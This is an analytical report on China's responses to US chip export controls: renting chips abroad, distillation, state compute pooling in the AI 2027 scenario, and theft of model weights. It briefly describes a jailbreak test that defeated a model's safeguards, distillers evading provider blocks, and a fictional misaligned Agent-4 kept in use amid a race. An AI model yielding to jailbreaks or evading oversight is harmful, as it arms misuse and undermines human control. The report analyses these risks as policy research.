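Several of China's largest companies took advantage of this. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 35,000 H100s. Carnegie adds that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through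 cloud services in third countries, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

The total number of chips that Chinese companies rent is very uncertain. King calculated that they could in principle have rented about 9 million H100-equivalents. That is what remains of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 after subtracting the chips that went to China, to companies that don't rent them out, and to the leading American labs. The deals that journalists have reported add up to only 670,000. King thinks the true number is closer to the lower figure, which would fit ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million, but cloud companies do not publish the number and apparently do not give it to the US government either.

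Rented chips probably matter more than their share of China's compute suggests. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that engineers repeatedly described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100". Graylin concludes that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Blackwell chips abroad. If so, losing the rented chips would hurt the development of new models most, while Chinese chips could still run existing ones.

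Chinese companies anticipated the November rule. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad* (2026) summarises a Reuters report from a few days earlier, based on three unnamed people, that some companies had asked data centres about reserving capacity and that a major cloud provider was discussing whether to secure some. After the rule appeared, Alibaba warned that it could affect some of the company's data centre plans abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). By 2 December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented computing to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

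Data centre operators reacted too. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, that banks have suspended loans for such projects, and that Nvidia has told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. This happened within three weeks, before officials had ruled on any published case, so it may reflect caution more than how strict the rule will be. A Chinese company can also try to rent through a front company, so over time the rule will work only as well as operators' checks on who their customers are.

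### Distillation

Distillation is another way around the chip shortage, because a company that copies the results of someone else's experiments needs to run fewer of its own. Developers put many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", keep the best answers and train a weaker "student" to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers because they can get repeated use out of one expensive query.

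The campaigns that worry American officials are far larger. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since late 2024 through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. American AI companies restrict access from China, so the six allegedly went through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams, and switched automatically to another channel when a provider blocked one. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

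The NSA, CISA and the FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself. They object to its scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms. They recommend that those companies watch for unusual patterns of use, share information about suspects, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable.

Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 first came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3. Even so, the list is weak evidence about what made the original R1 good, and that model first convinced many people that China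 was close behind.

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended it as a standard way to develop AI and said it was open to acting against cases of intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments. Distillation is not illegal, and developers in many countries use it. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages it as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but does not tell companies to use American models.

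### How much distillation explains

The security agencies call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' development. An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in this dispute, since Washington wants to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their work. Anthropic, which calls the practice "systematic industrial espionage", also has a stake because it is one of the companies whose models Chinese developers copy.

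There are good reasons to doubt the strongest version of the claim. Any developer could buy access to the same American models and distil them, yet according to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs pursuing the frontier. Those labs must therefore be contributing something that the American models' answers don't provide. A distilled model also learns only some of the original model's skills, and training it takes many chips. Anthropic agrees that distillation requires many chips, and argues that tighter chip controls would therefore also make it less effective.

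But distillation could still be essential to staying close. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use it as a shortcut to avoid building their own supply of training data. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. This suggests that distillation is better at helping a follower stay within a few months of the leader than at helping it overtake. Anthropic's summary of its second scenario describes Chinese companies "even overtaking America", but the scenario itself puts them a few months behind, which fits the evidence on distillation better.

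### Safety and leverage

A distilled model can have much of the original model's ability but few of its safeguards. The distilled model's developer chooses which answers to copy, and refusing dangerous requests is not among the skills that the American agencies list, which include coding, mathematics and carrying out tasks independently. Anthropic cites tests in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests to defeat a model's safeguards. A version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

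The tests do not show that distillation caused the difference. DeepSeek could have trained R1 to refuse such requests whether or not it used distillation, and a developer that used no American data could also skip that training. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It is more likely that these labs put less work into safeguards and that distillation lets them reach dangerous levels of ability sooner.

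Open release makes this harder to correct. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards and no one can recall it. Chinese labs have published many of their best models, though that may be changing. Anthropic sees them moving towards keeping the strongest ones private, and Graylin and colleagues note reports that Beijing is considering limits on exports of advanced models. Lab leaders told Graylin, however, that they felt no pressure to stop publishing. Some copied ability goes to the armed forces whether or not labs publish their models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

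Anthropic's other safety argument is that a close race leads companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate, while a lead of a year or two would leave time for both testing and regulation. This would work only if American companies used the time that way, and nothing in the export controls requires them to.

Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin that the controls make AI less safe, because a lab that is short of chips cuts corners on testing. They added that if the US government cared about safety, it would let them have more chips. Their argument has some merit, since testing does use compute. But Graylin also found that these labs treat safety mostly as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome. A lab with that attitude would probably use extra chips to build a better model rather than to do more testing.

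The case for leaving some routes open rests on the leverage that Huang sees in China's dependence on American chips. That leverage is most plausible for rented chips, because Washington can cut off access to them within months by acting against the operator. It cannot recover smuggled chips or remove what a Chinese model has learned from an American one. Rhodium Group concludes that the United States would have to shut down smuggling and unregulated renting whether it wanted to sell China access on its own terms or deny it access.

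Threatening to withdraw the chips also weakens the threat, as the changes to the 2027 budgets show. Graylin similarly argues that Washington can reverse its controls, but a Chinese company that has rebuilt its software for Huawei's chips is unlikely to go back. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, American sales give Washington less leverage than Huang hopes, because China will build its own chips whether or not it can buy Nvidia's.

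## Pooling chips in a state-led project

Unlike smuggling, renting and distillation, pooling uses chips already in the country. The government takes them from several companies and gives them to one project. This doesn't increase the country's total compute, but it can make the largest Chinese project several times bigger, and in *AI 2027* it keeps China in the race. China's actual policies for sharing compute, which exist partly because of the export controls, so far look more like a booking system for spare capacity than a merger of AI labs.

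### The merger in *AI 2027*

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China's General Secretary prefers factories to software and distrusts software companies. The Party has pushed hard on chipmaking but has done little for China's AI companies. In mid-2026, with DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain, hawks in the Party convince him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he starts to nationalise AI research.

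The companies must first tell each other what they have learned, but they share only ideas because each is still finishing its own work. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights and divide jobs between their data centres, so that one site trains a new model while a second generates data for it and a third runs experiments. Over about a year, the best researchers merge into a collective that DeepCent leads.

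Moving the chips takes longer. The government builds the CDZ at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, on the coast of Jiangsu province, with a huge data centre and secure housing and offices for the researchers. The site soon has enough electricity for the world's largest single cluster, but getting the chips to fill it will take at least another year. Beijing sends it more than 80 per cent of new chips at first, over 90 per cent by the end of 2026 and nearly all of them by August 2027. By then the site holds 5 million H100-equivalents and draws 4 gigawatts.

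Even this government does not get every chip. In mid-2026 the collective uses only about half of China's AI compute. Much of the rest runs services such as social media recommendations, or sits in small clusters too far apart to be much use. Some companies have also secured large orders of new chips and don't want to hand them all over. A year later, most of the chips still outside the project are at sites with weak security, which Beijing leaves out because it fears American cyberattacks. The fear is reasonable, since the American attacks of February 2027 do little damage largely because the CDZ has cut its connections to the outside world.

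### What pooling is worth

In the *AI 2027* scenario, China has 10 per cent of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and OpenBrain has 20 per cent. If five Chinese labs split China's share equally, each would have 2 per cent, a tenth of OpenBrain's share. *AI 2027* says that DeepCent now uses almost all of China's compute, but a footnote puts 60 per cent in the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) and another 15 per cent elsewhere, which DeepCent uses for less important work. Together, these give DeepCent 75 per cent of China's compute, or 7.5 per cent of the world's.

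| How China uses its 10 per cent | Largest Chinese project | Compared with OpenBrain at 20% | Compared with OpenBrain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal labs | 2% of world compute | 10% as much | 4% as much |
| One project with three-quarters of it | 7.5% | 38% as much | 15% as much |
| One project with all of it | 10% | 50% as much | 20% as much |

The last column covers the case where the United States pools too. In the story, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry in an emergency, to take other American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share to 50 per cent and leave DeepCent with 15 per cent as much compute as its rival. DeepCent would then be not much better off than one of five separate labs facing an OpenBrain that had not pooled. The merger therefore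 helps China most while American companies still compete with each other.

The gain from pooling also depends on how evenly the chips were divided among the labs beforehand. Merging five equal labs creates a project with five times the compute of any one of them. If one company already had half of the usable chips, a merger would only double its compute, and Beijing might gain nearly as much by keeping the labs separate and giving that company priority for new chips.

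Pooling worsens China's existing problem with incompatible chips. A single company can build its software around one make of chip, but a national project inherits every make its members bought. In the story this makes training slower and more likely to fail, until the stolen Agent-2 helps to fix the problem. Chinese companies have made some progress on compatibility. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B could run on chips from more than ten Chinese makers on the day it came out in November 2026. But training one model on several makes at once is harder than running a finished model on each make separately, because the chips must keep exchanging results and the slowest can hold up the rest.

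Putting 60 per cent of a country's compute in one place also creates a single point of failure. The CDZ's walls and severed cables protect it against hackers and spies, but a missile or a fault at the power plant could stop most Chinese AI research at once. In the month that DeepCent reaches 7.5 per cent, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres.

A real CDZ would also be hard to fill with chips. In December 2026, China has roughly 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents, fewer than the 5 million that the story puts at this site eight months later. Chinese companies rent about another million abroad, but Beijing cannot move those to Jiangsu. It could order companies to rent on the project's behalf, but under the November 2026 rule a large data centre serving Chinese customers needs an American licence, and the US could easily refuse one for a national AGI project.

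### State projects in other scenarios

Two Moonshots, one of RAND's "Day After AGI" games, opens with a Chinese state project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the game. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support after passing a threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

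RAND's summary of the exercise does not connect the Chinese programme to chip controls. In the summary, Beijing has already decided on the programme, and players have to judge whether the timetable is credible and how to respond. RAND needed an alarming opening, and a Chinese crash programme would be alarming whatever its cause, so Two Moonshots is not evidence that denying China chips would lead it to pool them.

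The $200 billion in RAND's premise is less than a third of the $650 billion that, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, America's four largest cloud companies have announced in AI spending for 2026. But China would struggle to spend that much on chips within a year. At the prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, $200 billion would buy about 11 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times what China has at home and about half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Smugglers could not move that many, and Huawei makes fewer than a million a year. A programme on this timetable would probably have to begin by taking chips from Chinese companies, so RAND's premise implies something like the merger in *AI 2027*, even though the summary describes only a budget and a deadline.

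*China's Mythos Moment*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in July 2026, describes scenarios in which the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, builds GLM 6, a hypothetical model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In the first scenario, the government lets Z.ai publish the weights. In the second, ministries and large state companies get the model early to repair their own systems, and the public later gets a weakened version.

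The state takes control only in the third scenario. New rules require companies to report major updates and give the government access before anyone else. After seeing what GLM 6 can do, officials reserve the full version for the government and the armed forces. Z.ai gets a lucrative contract, and the state "persuades" other labs to sign over much of their compute, including chips they rent in Southeast Asia. Researchers on the government side must surrender their passports. Z.ai still looks like an ordinary company from the outside and keeps releasing consumer models.

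Four of the staff gave this outcome odds of 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent. The sceptics argue that private companies have already built very good models without the state, and that Xi learned from his earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce such breakthroughs. Irene Zhang, who gave the 45 per cent, points to China's history of secret strategic projects. The "Two Bombs, One Satellite" nuclear and satellite programme was highly classified in its early years, and under Mao the government built secret cities in remote regions to protect its defence industry. She thinks a model would be easier to hide than a factory. But she also thinks staffing would be difficult, because China has few star AI researchers, they know each other, and many have worked abroad, which may make Beijing wary of giving them secret work.

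In ChinaTalk's scenario, a Chinese success sets off the takeover. The government seizes a model because it is too useful and too dangerous to release, then takes the other labs' chips. So of the three scenarios with a state project, only *AI 2027* gives the chip shortage a large part in the decision, and even there the leadership would not have acted without the hawks' fear of losing the race to AGI.

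### What Beijing had done by December 2026

The chip controls have encouraged a milder kind of pooling. China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) includes a National Unified Computing Power Network, meant to send computing jobs to data centres with spare capacity. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes this as an effort to get more out of the hardware the country already has. She argues that the government can do little more to speed up chipmaking, because the remaining problems are in engineering, but that it can do a lot to reduce waste.

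Local governments rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. Many companies and agencies also run their own small installations rather than use cloud services (one estimate that Schaefer cites puts China's cloud utilisation rate at 28 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in the United States). As a result, many small sites compete for the same few AI chips. The plan gives Beijing more say over where new sites go.

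Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, set out the timetable at an AI conference in July. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports his estimate that about 70 per cent of the country's computing resources were already in a single database that updates in real time. Over the next five years, he expects the network to start coordinating jobs among selected participants, at first within companies or between companies that already cooperate. It could take one or two decades before jobs can move freely between all providers.

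This is far slower than the merger in *AI 2027*, and the database only records where the chips are. Their owners still decide how to use them. Spare capacity in scattered data centres can run finished models or small experiments, but it is poorly suited to training a leading model, which needs many chips close together with very fast links. *AI 2027* leaves such small clusters out of its own project for the same reason. The database could still help if the government later wanted to requisition chips, because officials would already know where most of them were.

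The network is growing quickly. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) puts the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year. If officials count in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training, that equals about 2.2 million H100s, somewhat below outside estimates for chips in China. The state-owned operator China Mobile is setting up AI data-centre parks that each draw about a gigawatt, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That is about half the 2 gigawatts the CDZ draws in February 2027, but China Mobile is building several parks and selling computing from them, while the CDZ is a closed site with one user.

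Peng Cheng Laboratory comes closer to a national project. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, presents it as an example of the "whole-of-nation" approach, which Chinese officials call the new national system. Under this approach, the state brings companies and public laboratories together to master technologies for which China relies on others. The laboratory helps arrange partnerships that pool resources for training large models, and MERICS attributes such efforts partly to the chip controls. But ChinaTalk's staff name Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot as China's leading labs, and these are all companies that the state-backed laboratory has not absorbed.

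Those companies still compete hard. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls the domestic contest brutal. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three large companies from other parts of the technology industry are joining it, and compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all building language models from scratch. At the same July conference, however, Graylin and colleagues saw far fewer models in the 2026 exhibition than a year earlier, when it had featured more than 100. Well-funded newcomers are apparently replacing small companies that ran out of money, so the number of labs may fall a good deal without any order from Beijing.

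State money is also spreading through Chinese technology companies, as *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes. According to Graylin and colleagues, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and investors expect the state to back it. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the company's investors. China Daily reports that China Mobile has been involved in funding Moonshot, a DeepSeek rival.

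However, owning shares in a company does not necessarily let the state direct it. When DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026, it made investors put their money into a partnership that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages (The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026)). Graylin and colleagues found that companies with plans to expand abroad often resist official investment because they fear how foreigners will see it. A government with shares in several rivals could more easily push them to combine, but for now it is funding the competition between them.

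The best test so far of whether a shortage leads naturally to pooling was the American rule of November 2026, which threatened the rented chips that Chinese labs use to train their best models. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that if it lost access to computing abroad, the time between its major releases could stretch from six months to more than a year. Meanwhile, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance each revised their own spending plans. According to Chi and Xu's *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (2026), MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, scored his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed a lack of compute. His engineers had responded by redesigning the model so that about 0.2 per cent of the data enters its calculations.

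The Chinese labs' behavior shows no sign that Beijing has ordered them to merge or share chips. In *AI 2027*, by the end of 2026 the labs are sharing model weights and dividing up work, and nine-tenths of the country's new chips are going to a single site. Companies in that position would have little reason to plan their own chip purchases for 2027. The forecast looks wrong on this point, or at least early. But three weeks is very little time for a government to react to the November rule, and outsiders would struggle to detect the scenario's first step, in which labs quietly exchange ideas.

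Chinese labs already share many ideas by publishing them. Luong (2026) finds in *Two Loops* that most release their models' code and weights, and credits this openness with helping them stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. A lab that reads a rival's technical report doesn't have to repeat the rival's experiments. Publishing gives China part of what the merger provides in the story, without a central project, though American labs can read the same reports.

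### AGI or everyday use

Whether Beijing would go as far as creating a CDZ depends on what it wants from AI. If it expected AGI within a year or two and believed that whoever built it first would dominate, it would have good reason to put every chip into one project. If it instead wanted AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, it would need those chips spread around the country to run finished models.

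There is some evidence that China is committed to AGI. The new Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the last one, according to Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina, and its language about winning the "strategic initiative" sounds military. Paul Triolo, another contributor, notes that the plan includes exploring both ultra-large computing clusters and AGI. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that state institutions have also invested in DeepSeek while Liang was repeatedly telling investors that he remained committed to AGI. A serious secret project would also be designed to leave few traces in public plans.

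Most of the public record suggests that China's priority is everyday use of AI. Johanna Costigan observes in DigiChina that the Five-Year Plan contains a single modest reference to AGI, in wording closer to "general-purpose AI" than to a machine that matches human intelligence. The government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI. Both documents place far more emphasis on "AI+", the programme for using AI across the economy. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials preoccupied with widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

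Beijing's response to the H200 is more revealing than either document. Brookings reports that after Washington loosened its controls on the chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that thought AGI was a year away would have taken every H200 it could get and left protecting Huawei for later. Limiting imports makes sense only if Beijing expects the contest to last long enough for China to benefit from self-sufficiency.

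The plan also moves away from central command over research. Ben Murphy writes in DigiChina that it gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods, partners and spending on state-funded projects, because the government worries that discoveries in state laboratories too rarely become products. Charles Sun adds that the state influences companies mainly through prices, with cheap electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips and a proposed 20 per cent advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls such an arrangement "managed pluralism".

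The two goals overlap more than the American debate suggests. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term aim among several. American companies describe what they are building in similar terms. The disagreement is mostly about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive lead. If China's leaders came to believe that it would, they already have the companies and state investors to change course.

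Pooling chips this way would leave fewer for AI+. If 80 per cent of new chips went to one site, factories and hospitals would get very few, and local officials, whose superiors judge them partly on jobs and business growth, would have weaker results to report. A worse shortage makes the choice harder, because a single project needs a larger share of the chips to stay competitive and the rest of the economy has fewer to spare. Strict chip controls could therefore push Beijing towards a CDZ, or persuade it that the race for the largest models is lost and that its chips would be more useful elsewhere. Evidence up to December 2026 suggests the second is more likely, though a public demonstration that AI had given the United States a decisive military advantage could change that quickly.

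### The effect on safety

A merger would remove one reason for Chinese labs to release models before testing them fully. Five labs competing for customers risk losing business to each other if they delay a model, while a single state project would not. The project would also probably stop publishing its model weights, which would make it less likely to give criminals or terrorists dangerous capabilities. Beijing may want some of this protection without a merger. In July it was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, according to *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026).

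A CDZ might also simplify talks with the United States. Any agreement to limit AI development has to cover whoever controls the chips, and a CDZ would put the chips under one leadership and mostly at one site. Satellite images would easily reveal a 4-gigawatt data centre beside a nuclear plant, but not what it was training. The secrecy that protects such a site from American spies would also keep inspectors out unless Beijing admitted them.

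Secrecy also creates a more immediate problem. Foreign researchers can download Chinese models today and look for faults, and Chinese labs can examine each other's work. Nobody outside a CDZ could inspect the models built there. The project's own staff might notice that a model was misaligned, but they would live on a guarded site and work for the institution they were criticising. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower alerts the world to the problems with OpenBrain's Agent-4, but a similar disclosure from Tianwan seems unlikely.

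The project's safety would depend largely on what its supervisors thought safety meant. Xi said at the July conference that AI must always remain under human control. But Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators focus on political content and information security, and give little attention to the risk that an advanced system could escape control. Officials with those priorities could run a very secure project and still overlook a misaligned model. Their mistake would then apply to nearly all of China's most advanced AI, whereas if several labs worked separately, one might make a different choice.

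The people in charge would also gain a great deal of power. In ChinaTalk's third scenario, the government uses its private version of GLM 6 to hack weaker countries, and by early 2027 it has frightened Paraguay into dropping its recognition of Taiwan. At home, it would hold tools for surveillance and persuasion that no company, court or province could match. An American project that pooled compute under a small committee, roughly as happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, would raise a similar worry.

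Pooling would probably make the race with the United States closer. DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain when the American committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and that gap is the main argument for continuing to use it. Five separate labs, each with a tenth of OpenBrain's compute, would probably have been much further behind, giving the committee more time to investigate.

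## Stealing model weights

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has only half as much compute as OpenBrain even after pooling its chips, and its models are weaker. China's government narrows the gap by stealing the weights of OpenBrain's best model. Weights are the product of all the compute a company has used in training, so a thief who copies them gets the benefit of chips that China could not buy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that cost and would need only the chips to run the model and some knowledge of its design.

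### The theft in *AI 2027*

In the story, the chip shortage also slows China's progress in algorithms. OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its research, but China's weaker models can't help Chinese researchers as much. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that in early 2026, stealing Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent.

In AI 2027, Chinese spies constantly steal algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain, a fictional US AI company. Stealing the model weights is a much bigger operation, because they form a huge file on a well-guarded server. China's intelligence agencies think they can do it, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. In mid-2026, China's leadership therefore has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, which OpenBrain may by then protect too well.

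In "AI 2027", China waits for a better model instead of stealing Agent-1. By January 2027, Agent-2 can triple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, a gain of 200 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent Agent-1 offered a year earlier. On that crude measure, waiting was worthwhile even if it cut the chance of a successful theft by almost three-quarters. But China also lost months in which it could have been using Agent-1, and nobody in Beijing could have known in 2026 how good the next model would be.

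OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2. Officially, only about 200 of its staff and 50 government officials know what the model can do. But China has had spies in the company for years, some of whom it coerces through their families. In February the President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract, too late to stop China from stealing the weights. OpenBrain detects the transfer, and the White House soon knows that China was responsible.

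The President orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. China therefore suffers little for the theft, though repeating it becomes much harder. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and by May another theft of the same kind would take more than three months. A rival two months behind could build a similar model itself in less time, so stealing one would be of little use.

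China goes back to stealing algorithmic secrets. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, survives the new security checks and passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. In August the US government catches the spy by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, and from then on DeepCent has to rely on its own research.

### What a stolen model does not provide

DeepCent needs chips to run Agent-2, but its main difficulty is having enough for experiments. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6 per cent of its compute, so a project with half as many chips could still run a very large number of AI researchers. A shortage of chips for experiments also holds back OpenBrain. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a person, but they speed up its algorithmic research only about 50 times.

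By August 2027 DeepCent is using Agent-2 and has trained it further, but DeepCent still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. Its progress multiplier is 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain.

DeepCent is "two months behind" in the sense that it has reached roughly the point where OpenBrain was in June, but because of these multipliers, it would probably need more than two months to catch up if OpenBrain paused. With a multiplier of 10, DeepCent would need five months to do the research that OpenBrain does in two months with a multiplier of 25. The actual time would probably be shorter than five months, because OpenBrain was slower in June than in August and DeepCent's AI would keep improving.

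A stolen model also goes out of date quickly. OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March, a month after the theft. Stolen methods may be more useful than a stolen model to a country without enough chips, because they reduce the number it needs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend still holds, stealing eight months' worth of a rival's unpublished methods would help about as much as doubling the number of chips.

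Methods are also easier to steal than weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes that the most important ideas from a month of research fit into 10 kilobytes of text, a few pages that an employee could probably remember. The weights take up about 2 terabytes. Dean expects about 2,000 people at the leading American company to have access to such ideas in 2026, and up to 1 per cent of them, or about 20 people, to be leaking to China. This estimate is guesswork, though it starts from roughly the rate of spying among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project.

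### RAND's security levels

RAND's report on model weights defines five security levels according to how capable an attacker a company can keep out. Dean gives the resources behind each kind of attack:

| Level | Attackers the company can keep out | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
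| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million, several months and about 10 people |
| 4 | Routine operations by state agencies | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people |

OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on data centres by late 2025. If Chinese leaders believed that AI would decide the balance of power, they would probably be willing to spend 1 per cent of that, or $1 billion, to get the resulting model, even though this is a lot for a hacking operation. Level 5 is therefore the relevant standard for the theft in the story.

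In Dean's version of the scale, a company reaches a level when it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing its weights within two months. A company at level 3 may still stop a stronger attacker, such as a state, but it cannot count on doing so.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has reached level 3 by mid-2026. The real companies seem to be at about that level or slightly below. Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to a report of 4 December 2026 summarised by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading companies in general at about the same level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guesses that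 most of them are between levels 2 and 3.

All of these are informal judgements or accounts from unnamed people, and the companies have good reasons not to publish details of their weaknesses. But Anthropic's policy supports them. When the company introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said they were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted it. AI 2027's claim that no American AI project is on track to be secure against states by 2027 therefore still looks right.

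### What thieves are known to have taken

Nobody has publicly established that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model. RAND counts one leading model that had leaked by 2024, and arguably a second. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and people outside the companies who had received access leaked them. No evidence links either leak to a government.

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While secretly working with companies in China, Ding had copied files about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. The files did not include a model, but they could have helped a country trying to build its own AI hardware. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions another case, in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in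 2023 and took private information about the company's technology.

Hackers also target people around the AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that, according to the security company Proofpoint, a group aligned with China impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts. The finding shows an interest in American AI policy rather than an attempt to steal model weights.

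The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no state has stolen a leading model. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that had stolen a model would want to hide the theft, and the victim might never discover it or might prefer not to tell anyone.

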